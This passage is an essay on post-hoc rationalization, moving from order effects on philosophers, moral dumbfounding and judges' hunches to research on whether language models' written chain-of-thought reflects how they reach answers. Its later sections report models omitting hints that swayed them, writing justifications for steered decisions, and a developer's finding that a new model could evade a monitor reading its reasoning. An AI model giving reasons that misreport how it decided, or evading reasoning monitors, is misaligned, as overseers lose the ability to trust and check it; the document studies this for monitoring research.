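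Experiments had already shown that irrelevant details sway laypeople's judgements about such cases. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, some philosophers replied that these results needn't apply to trained experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by varying the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups saw the cases. People who saw Push first tended to condemn pushing the man and then to rate diverting the boxcar as equally bad. Those who saw Switch first tended to accept diverting the boxcar but still condemned pushing the man, and only about half rated the two acts alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other two groups.

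At the end, participants said whether using a death as a means is better than, worse than or the same as causing one as a side effect. They had all read the same cases by then, so the order gave them no extra information, but it still affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine. The effect was larger when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether someone whose recklessness happens to kill is more to blame than someone equally reckless but lucky.

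| Who answered, and which orders varied | Endorsed the doctrine after an order that encouraged different ratings | Endorsed it after an order that encouraged equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, Switch and Push | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, both pairs of cases | 70% | 28% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and expertise in ethics, both pairs | 62% | 29% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman propose that many philosophers judged the cases first and then accepted whichever principle fitted their judgements. If so, a philosopher who said she condemned pushing the man because of the doctrine would have the order backwards.

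A philosopher who fits principles to her judgements about cases is using a respected method in ethics, and could defend herself by saying so, but the method depends on her judgements being responses to the cases. If she would have rejected the doctrine after reading the same cases in another order, her judgements are poor evidence for it.

Reading Switch first may also have reminded some philosophers of the doctrine, which they then used to judge Push. The researchers asked about the doctrine only afterwards, so they can't rule this out. However, the order of the cases about luck affected support for the doctrine too, even though those cases have nothing to do with it. That is easier to explain if the luck cases put philosophers in the habit of treating similar acts alike, or of treating them differently.

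The evidence about principles is mixed. Among philosophers, order affected support for the doctrine and for a principle about moral luck, but not for a principle that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. Among non-philosophers, the pattern was the reverse. The researchers later called this evidence tentative and highly dependent on context.

The effect of order on judgements about the cases is better established. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds after each case and consider how they would respond to a different version of it. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among people who said they were experts on these questions, or who said they had held a stable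 opinion before the experiment.

### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that most moral judgements come before the reasons for them. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he proposed a model with four main steps:

1. Someone hears about an act and at once feels that it is right or wrong. This intuition produces her judgement.
2. If she needs reasons, she looks for them afterwards.
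3. She gives these reasons to other people, who may change their minds if the reasons lead them to a new intuition.
4. Other people's judgements also influence hers directly, even if they give no reasons.

Haidt accepts that a person can sometimes reason her way to a judgement against her intuition, or form a new intuition by imagining someone else's position. He thinks this is rare, and suggests that following an argument to a disturbing conclusion may be common only among philosophers. The order effects give some reason to doubt that philosophers are an exception.

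Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews with 30 University of Virginia students, which he conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in 2000 and never published in a journal. In one story, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked whether this was wrong and challenged every reason the students gave, reminding those who mentioned birth defects of the contraception and telling those who feared emotional damage that there was none. Many ran out of reasons but still said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*.

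The argument is that a judgement can't have rested on its stated reasons if it survives the loss of all of them. Likewise, the hostile juror would find another reason if the fingerprints turned out to be someone else's. The argument works, however, only if the students really gave up their reasons.

In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argue that people who seem dumbfounded usually do have reasons for their judgement. Participants in their studies tended not to believe that the act was harmless, even though the story said it was. Someone who thinks that such a relationship will probably damage a family doesn't change her mind because an interviewer tells her that this one didn't. She may stop mentioning harm simply because he has made it clear that he won't accept that answer. People can also object to the risk that the pair took, just as most of us would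 condemn a drunk driver who got home without hitting anyone. Others think it wrong to break an important moral rule even if nobody suffers, and facts about contraception don't address that objection. When Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who held a reason of either kind, hardly any dumbfounded people remained.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that your judgement rests on it. This is the difference between propositional and doxastic justification. A participant who ticks a statement about harm may not have thought of harm until the researchers suggested it. So in the first of three studies, McHugh and colleagues asked people for their reasons immediately after the story. When they set aside only those who named a reason unprompted and later endorsed it, dumbfounding reappeared. In the other two studies,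 they also asked whether people applied the same concern about harm to other situations, and few did so consistently.

These stricter conditions may go too far, because a person could respond to a danger without being able to name it, like Siegel's customer in the post office. A more informative test would vary how dangerous the act is and check whether people's judgements change to match, including those of people who never mention danger.

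Haidt also tested the intuition more directly. In 2005 he and Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust at an ordinary word, such as "often". Some of them then condemned a student representative described in a story as someone who "often" picked discussion topics that appealed to both students and professors. One said he seemed to be up to something. The feeling had nothing to do with the representative's conduct, and the participant invented a reason to fit it. But everyone in the experiment was highly susceptible to hypnosis, and Landy and Goodwin pooled many studies in 2015 and found that disgust from an unrelated source has very little effect on moral judgements on average. The experiment shows that people can reach a moral judgement this way, but not how often they do.

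### The judge's hunch

Judges usually have to explain their decisions. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, said openly that the explanation came after the decision. In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), he described studying all the material in a case, brooding over it and waiting for a hunch about what was right. A good judge, he wrote, then worked hard to justify the hunch to himself and to make it "pass muster with his critics".

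Hutcheson was defending this practice. He was an experienced judge, and his hunches came after he had read the evidence and the law, much as Poincaré's ideas came after days of work. But Poincaré could then look for a proof, and he would have failed to find one if his idea had been wrong, whereas a judge whose hunch is wrong may still be able to write a respectable opinion.

Some legal scholars concluded from accounts like Hutcheson's that legal rules don't really decide cases. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom answered them in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) by separating how a judge reaches a decision from how she justifies it, as Reichenbach had done for science. He imagined a scientist who writes many chemical combinations on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces that it is a vaccine against cancer. The method is absurd, but the vaccine might still work, and other scientists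 would test it. In the same way, Wasserstrom argued, critics should ask whether the law supports a judge's decision, however she reached it.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a decision merely because it began as a hunch, but the comparison is weaker where the law leaves room for either result. A trial of the vaccine can go badly however much the scientist likes it, and there is no comparable test for a verdict. If a judge could have written an equally sound opinion for the other side, her published opinion doesn't explain why this defendant lost. He has good reason to want to know, especially if someone else in the same legal position won.

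In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn tested what influences judges' decisions. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case, with briefs, a statute, the trial judgment and a precedent (an earlier decision on a similar question). They randomly assigned each judge one of two precedents, which supported different outcomes, and either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant, whose personal characteristics were legally irrelevant. This let them measure the separate effects of the precedent and the defendant.

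The judges were much more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet their written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal considerations, and did not mention what the defendant was like.

The experiment can't show which judges the defendant's character swayed, since some would have upheld either conviction. With only 32 judges, it could also have missed a modest effect of precedent. Another limitation is that few American judges are used to international criminal law. A larger experiment makes chance a less likely explanation for the results. In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues gave a similar case to 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France, India and the United States. The effect of precedent was barely detectable, and they estimated that it was smaller than that of the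 defendant's irrelevant characteristics.

Readers take a legal opinion to set out the grounds of the decision. If a judge cites a precedent that made no difference to her decision, the opinion is misleading even if its legal argument is correct. This is so even if she doesn't expressly say that she ignored the defendant's character, and even if she believes that she ignored it.

### What a duty to give reasons can do

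Requiring reasons can still be useful when a judge starts from a hunch. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a decision, failed, and changed it. The duty to give reasons rules out any hunch for which the judge can find no acceptable argument, so the decision depends on the argument even though a hunch suggested it. This constrains judges strongly where a statute is clear, but only weakly where there are good arguments on both sides.

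The effect of having to give reasons also depends on when people learn that they must. Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to someone else. People thought more carefully and self-critically if they learned of this before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience thought. If they knew the audience's opinion, they tended to move towards it. If they had already committed themselves, they mostly looked for ways to defend what they had said. A judge knows from the start that she will have to explain her decision, which should help. But if she settles on a hunch early, she may spend most of her legal research looking for ways to defend it.

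The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiments had to give reasons, but the defendant's character still influenced them. They had under an hour, no colleagues to persuade and no higher court that might overrule them. The results show that writing down reasons isn't enough to remove the influence, though a real appeal might expose some of it.

Reasons can also restrict a judge's later decisions. As the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995), someone who gives a reason normally commits herself to something more general than the decision in front of her. Suppose a judge frees a likeable defendant and writes that merely being present at a crime isn't enough for a conviction. The next defendant who was merely present may be unpleasant, but his lawyer can quote her ruling. The reason may not have influenced her first decision, but it can determine the second if she takes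 it seriously. The mayor who declares that a police chief must have a law degree faces the same constraint if her favourite for the next vacancy doesn't have one.

### Reasoning to persuade

In all these cases, people are better at finding support for their own view than at finding faults in it. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think this is roughly what we should expect. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argued that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments, rather than to help individuals reach better conclusions alone.

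On this view, a person trying to convince someone needs only a one-sided search for reasons. She doesn't need to look for objections, because the listener will supply them, and she can start with a weak argument and improve it if he isn't satisfied. The listener has to be more careful, since he could end up believing something false. So we would expect people to be lazy about their own arguments and demanding about other people's, and to reason better in a group whose members disagree than alone.

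Results from Wason's four-card selection task fit the prediction about groups. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to students in 1998, 9% of those who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with about three-quarters of the groups. Some groups reached the right answer although none of their members had started with it, so the groups weren't just following their best member.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested the prediction about laziness with a trick adapted from the choice blindness experiments. Participants solved short problems and gave an argument for each answer. In one problem, they had to say what follows about the fruit in a shop that sells apples, among other things, if none of the apples are organic. The right answer is that some of the fruit is not organic, but people often say that none of it is organic, or that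 nothing follows.

Participants then saw each problem again, with their own answer and someone else's answer and argument, and decided whether the other person had convinced them. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as another person's, and labelled an answer she had not given as hers.

Some participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong, so they weren't simply dismissing any argument they thought was someone else's. Many could apparently have seen the fault from the start, but didn't look for it when they were giving the argument themselves.

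However, the switch both made the participant's own argument look like a stranger's and presented a different answer as hers. She may have rejected the argument partly to defend that answer, as the theory would also predict, and the experiment can't separate this from a general strictness towards other people's arguments. The percentages also leave out participants who noticed the switch, who may have thought about their arguments more carefully in the first place.

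The main objection to Mercier and Sperber is that reasoning originally evolved to help us find out what is true. A good argument persuades only listeners who can already tell that it is good, so the ability to recognise good arguments must have been useful before anyone could exploit it. The obvious use is finding out what is true. If arguments had only ever served to persuade people, it would also be surprising that the kinds that convince us can help us build bridges and predict eclipses.

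Mercier and Sperber have part of an answer. They think a listener benefits from judging arguments because it lets her learn from people she doesn't fully trust. Speakers and listeners could then have improved together, as better persuasion made better judgement more useful. This explains why persuasive arguments tend to be better than arbitrary ones, since listeners who fell for bad arguments would have been worse off. But a listener who can judge whether a stranger's evidence supports his conclusion could also judge evidence she finds herself. It is hard to see why that use should have mattered less, for instance to a hunter working out from tracks which way an animal went.

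Theories also disagree about what reasoning is for. Yong, Li and Kanazawa, in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, think that people give reasons largely to keep a coherent picture of themselves and the world, even if that makes the picture somewhat less accurate. Cushman thinks that rationalizing extracts useful information from habits and instincts. An ability can also serve purposes it didn't evolve for. Even if reasoning evolved for winning arguments, a judge working alone can use it to discover that her hunch was wrong.

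## Written reasoning in language models

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can change a single detail and see the effect. Spamann and Klöhn could not give the same judge the same appeal again with a different defendant, because the judge would have remembered it. Researchers can also rewrite a model's reasoning partway through or measure what happens inside the model.

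A model produces text one token at a time. It converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which a stack of layers transforms. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. To write a chain of thought, it repeats this for several sentences or pages before giving its answer.

Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 36. It can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. If it writes 282 (47 × 6) and then 1410 (47 × 30), later passes only have to add them, so the text is part of the computation. But the answer may have been in the model's training data, and its activations may favour 1692 before it writes anything. In that case, the written steps don't produce the answer, which was already fixed. Extra text could even help whatever its content, because every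 token gives the model another pass.

In all these cases, the answer comes after the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that this order doesn't show that the reasoning caused the answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, does sums without writing any steps. They built a copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret, called *features*. For example, one feature might respond to numbers ending in 9. They then mapped how the features influenced one another as the model reached an answer.

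Researchers found that a language model used two parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together the pathways gave 95.

The table feature also appeared in unexpected places, such as a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. In a dependence test on a step that never appears in the text, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

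The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum in this conversation and found the same two pathways as before.

Claude's explanation is a reconstruction. Carrying the 1 is a sound way to get 95, but the tracing showed that Claude got there differently. Both methods use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but Claude used an estimate where the schoolbook method carries the 1. The researchers asked how Claude got the answer, not why 95 is right, so we can't excuse the reply as an answer to a different question, as we could with Swati and her stockings. It is harder to say whether Claude confabulated, because that depends on whether a model believes anything.

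Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of a sum can differ from how it did the sum. The model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do them "in its head" without such guidance. Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves similarly, by drawing on common beliefs about what would produce such an answer.

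Lindsey and colleagues' tracing gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covered a small part of what the model was doing. Claude gave its explanation after its answer of 95, so the explanation wasn't a chain of thought and couldn't have helped produce the answer.

Researchers also traced some of Claude's chains of thought. In one problem, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the tracing showed that it did use the square root of 64. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5. When the question included a hint that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the hints, Claude's written steps in the cosine problem changed to reach whatever answer the hint suggested, but it still got the square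 root problem right every time.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning without seeing inside the model, by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their reasoning argued for A on other grounds and didn't mention the pattern.

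Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's 39%.

These experiments show that the answer depended on something the text left out, but not that the steps in the text had no effect. A model might really use its written argument to rule out two of four options, then choose between the other two because of the hint. The text would leave out something important, but changing the argument against the first two options could still change the answer. The 25% figure measures how often Claude disclosed one influence, not how much of the rest of its reasoning was genuine.

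### The same question both ways round

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary text. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", so a model that answered Yes to both had given at least one wrong answer.

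When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked the reverse, whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered No in 126 of 200 attempts. One of its arguments this time was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might look reasonable alone, but no single rule would produce both, because the second rejects the kind of comparison that the first makes.

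The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. A pair failed if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than the other, and its mistakes followed a general lean towards Yes or No on questions of that kind.

| Model | Year of release | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 7.42% |
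| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 2025 | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 2024 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 2025 | 0.04% |

Some of these failures may have an innocent explanation. Changing the order of a question could change which facts the model recalls, so that it uses the wrong release date for a film in one case and the right date in the other, and reaches both answers by the reasoning it writes. In the typical model, about half of the failed pairs involved only inconsistent facts of this kind. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models chose facts to fit an answer, partly because they found signs of the lean towards Yes or No in a model's activations before it began to reason. The evidence that the written reasoning was fitted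 to the answer is stronger for the 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

The low rates at the bottom of the table don't show that those models' reasoning is faithful, because the test can detect only reconstructions that lead to contradictory answers. A model that has memorized which of two films came out first will answer both questions correctly, and so pass, even if the reasoning it writes has no effect on its answers.

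Arcuschin and colleagues also checked correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. It tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any larger n. The answer is right, but the text contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the model this step in a separate conversation, it labeled the step invalid.

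If Claude jumped to its conclusion from one failed attempt, the text is accurate except for the claim about careful examination. The rest is a bad argument honestly reported, like the driver's route from the old map.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A more direct way to test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, cutting the reasoning after each sentence. If the answer is the same however early they cut, it was probably settled before the model wrote the later sentences. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the final answer changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied with the task and the size of the model, and larger models' answers sometimes did not depend on it.

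Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, repeated the cutting test on two large models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They combined it with a *probe*, a small program trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations. They also used a third model to judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

On fairly easy questions that mostly needed recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, well before a reader could find it in the text. Stopping the models when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% with about the same accuracy. On difficult graduate-level science questions, both the probe and the forced answers began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. A reader's ability to find the answer in DeepSeek-R1's text improved at almost exactly the same pace, but with GPT-OSS's text it lagged slightly. So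 the same model may need its written reasoning for some questions but not for others.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only problems where the written reasoning clearly helped. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a version of Gemma 4. Typically, one sentence raised the model's confidence in its final answer far more than any other, and the answer hardly changed after that. Gemma often reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

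For gpt-oss-20b, they also altered numbers in its reasoning on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, adding or subtracting up to 5:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged after alterations before the turning point | Answer unchanged after alterations past it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier steps clearly mattered. Scalena and colleagues call the later ones "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. This seems too strong, because many of the later sentences check the answer, and a check that normally leaves a correct answer alone might still have changed a wrong one. The comparison is also uneven, because the model still had all its original working when the researchers altered the later numbers. Even so, altering half of those numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

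### Answers fixed before the text

If a probe can predict an answer before the model writes a word, the answer may not depend on the reasoning at all. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on small models from 2024, in the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered questions with two options, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A probe score of 1 means that it separates the two answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

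| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the model gained most from writing out its reasoning. This fits the idea that the model worked out many of those answers as it wrote.

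Cox and colleagues tested whether the models needed their reasoning by taking questions they had answered correctly and replacing the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sport, where the probe had scored 0.956. The model seems to have needed its reasoning to reach many of these answers, even though the probe could predict them before the reasoning began.

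They also replaced the reasoning with a misleading version. Every model then changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task, although reasoning had added little or nothing to most models' accuracy there. As with the schoolboy who gives up his remembered total, such a change doesn't show that the original answer came from the reasoning.

Cox and colleagues tested whether what the probe had found affects the answer by *steering* the model, which means adding numbers to its activations to push them in a chosen direction. Pushing towards the opposite answer often flipped the answer, more often than an equally strong push in a random direction did. The reasoning changed too. In one case it included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer the researchers had pushed the model towards. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion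 didn't follow from them.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same pattern when two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decided whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. A probe could predict the decision very well before either model began to write. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and the direction of steering.

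In one example, a user asks Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen reasons that it can't play the song and says so. With steering, it notes the same problem but then argues that, since the user wants the song and the volume tool is available, the correct action is to set the volume to 100. Qwen wrote a justification for a decision that the researchers' steering had caused.

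These experiments show that models can write reasons for an answer that those reasons did not produce. They are weaker evidence that models normally do so, because both teams kept steering the model while it wrote. Steering throughout the reasoning can change the steps as well as the conclusion, and it doesn't show that an unsteered model had already decided.

Probes can also mislead when researchers use them partway through the text. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names a possible answer, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name. They trained probes on moments when Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate that it would later reject. The probes identified that candidate 97% of the time, but the model's eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect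 a decision may therefore be detecting only the next word. This isn't always the case, since the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate with a different model, task and type of probe. Boppana and colleagues' results are also less open to this doubt than most, because making the models answer early gave similar results.

### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Developers sometimes produce reconstructions on purpose. To train a model to reason, they need examples of reasoning, but often have only questions and good answers. They can give both to a model and ask it to write the steps in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that a model trained on this text learns to reason as if it already had the answer, which it won't have for a new question.

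Peng and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, telling the model writing the examples not to reveal the answer until the end, and found that it made the reasoning depend on the answer more, even though it kept some of the answer's words out. They measured this dependence by comparing how uncertain the model was about each next token with and without the answer in view. The more the answer reduces this uncertainty, the more it is guiding the text. The researchers compare the result with people who try not to think of something and have to keep it in mind to avoid it.

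Instructing the model to hide the answer worked less well than having it write an outline first, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, and then fill it in. Text written from an outline depended less on the answer, and a model trained on a refined version scored up to 10 points higher than one trained on text written with the instruction.

Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, wanted models to imitate Supreme Court justices, British prime ministers, podcast hosts and Reddit users, but had records only of what these people said, not of what they were thinking. If someone in a café orders orange juice, a model might attribute this to thirst, but thirst would explain ordering water just as well. A better explanation is that she likes orange juice.

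Their method therefore hides what the person did and asks a model to guess it from the situation and the suggested reason. It keeps the reason that leads to the best guess. In comparisons based on GPT-5-mini, reasons chosen this way led to the better imitation 53.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues say that passing this test doesn't show that a reason was the person's own. The person who ordered the juice may have done so because the waiter recommended it.

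### Explanations that predict behaviour

The same idea can test a model's explanations of itself. If a model correctly explains what its answer depends on, the explanation should help someone predict how it will answer a slightly different question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models would then predict its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it.

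The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Morris and colleagues found something similar in people, who knew better than their observers which features had determined their choice of home. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations addressed to the user.

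In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

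This is the best evidence that models' explanations are often informative, but it concerns what an answer depends on, not how the model computed it. An explanation could correctly say that age decided a diagnosis even if the model combined age with the other facts in a way it never described. A related difficulty in improving faithfulness is that methods which raise a model's score on one measure may not raise it on another, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns.

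### The newest models

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models need the written steps less often. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the leading developers had reported by mid-October 2026. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, could complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any chain of thought. It also reported a substantial fall in how well people or other models could detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning. Anthropic had raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative.

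A model that can do a task without writing anything may still write out its reasoning accurately. But there are now more tasks where the written reasoning could be a reconstruction, and results from models that needed their written steps may not apply when a model doesn't need them. OpenAI found that Astra could evade a monitor reading its reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to try. OpenAI had seen no evidence of Astra hiding one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else.

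Outsiders can rarely check such reports, because they don't have the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers share this reasoning with qualified third parties. They accept that developers have legitimate reasons not to publish it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

Readers may get a summary instead of a model's original reasoning. For example, the chain of thought that OpenAI published for its 2026 proof on the unit distance problem was a rewritten summary of what the model had produced. The problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

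The summary can help a mathematician follow the proof, but it may not show how the model found it. The summary may differ from the model's original text, and that text may differ from the computation. Someone with the original text could remove the passage where the main idea first appears, let the model continue, and see whether it still finds the proof. This would test whether the model relied on that passage. Changing the summary can't test this, because the model didn't use the summary to find the proof.

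## What a reconstructed justification is worth as evidence

A mathematician can check a model's proof and accept the theorem without knowing how the model found it. It is tempting to treat every justification this way:

1. Whether premises support a conclusion depends only on the premises and the conclusion.
2. A reconstruction can have true premises that support its conclusion.
3. So someone deciding whether to believe the conclusion can ignore how the speaker reached it.

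The second claim is hard to deny. The driver who turned by habit could point to real roadworks, and Archimedes' geometrical proof was more rigorous than the balancing argument he had used to find the answer.

The first claim is true of proofs, because nothing else we learn can undo a valid proof from true premises. But further information can weaken most other evidence. Roadworks on the bridge are a reason to take the ring road, but a poor one if a lorry has overturned on the ring road. How strongly a premise supports a conclusion therefore depends on what else the listener knows, which can include facts about the speaker.

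The third claim also assumes that the listener can check the premises and isn't missing anything important. Often he has only what the speaker chose to tell him. He does know that she found an argument, but how much that supports her conclusion depends on how easily she could have found one if she had been wrong.

### When finding an argument is evidence

Suppose a friend has a hunch and looks for an argument for it that you would accept. Let a be the chance that she finds one if her claim is true, and b the chance that she finds one if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, finding one multiplies the odds that her claim is true by a/b. If the odds start even, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.01, they become 60 to 1, or about 98%. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.85, they become only about 1.1 to 1, or 53%.

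If she fails, the odds change by a factor of (1 − a)/(1 − b) instead. Every row of the table starts from even odds, and the last row uses invented figures for a proof that is hard to find but almost impossible to fake.

| | a | b | Chance the claim is true if she finds an argument | Chance if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding listener | 0.6 | 0.01 | 98% | 29% |
| Easily satisfied listener | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
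| Checked proof | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 99.999% | 47% |

If someone can defend almost any conclusion, a successful defense is weak evidence that the conclusion is true, but a rare failure is informative. Finding a proof, by contrast, nearly settles whether a conjecture is true, while failing to find one barely changes the odds, because most attempts fail even when the conjecture is true.

The blog post *Explanation vs Rationalization* compares subjects by how much room they leave for a motivated argument. A physicist may predict from long experience what a gyroscope will do, then work out an explanation from physical principles to convince you. She already holds the conclusion, but it's hard to derive a wrong answer from those principles. An interior designer who feels that your sofa belongs by the window can also look for reasons, but she could probably have found reasons to put it against the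 opposite wall too.

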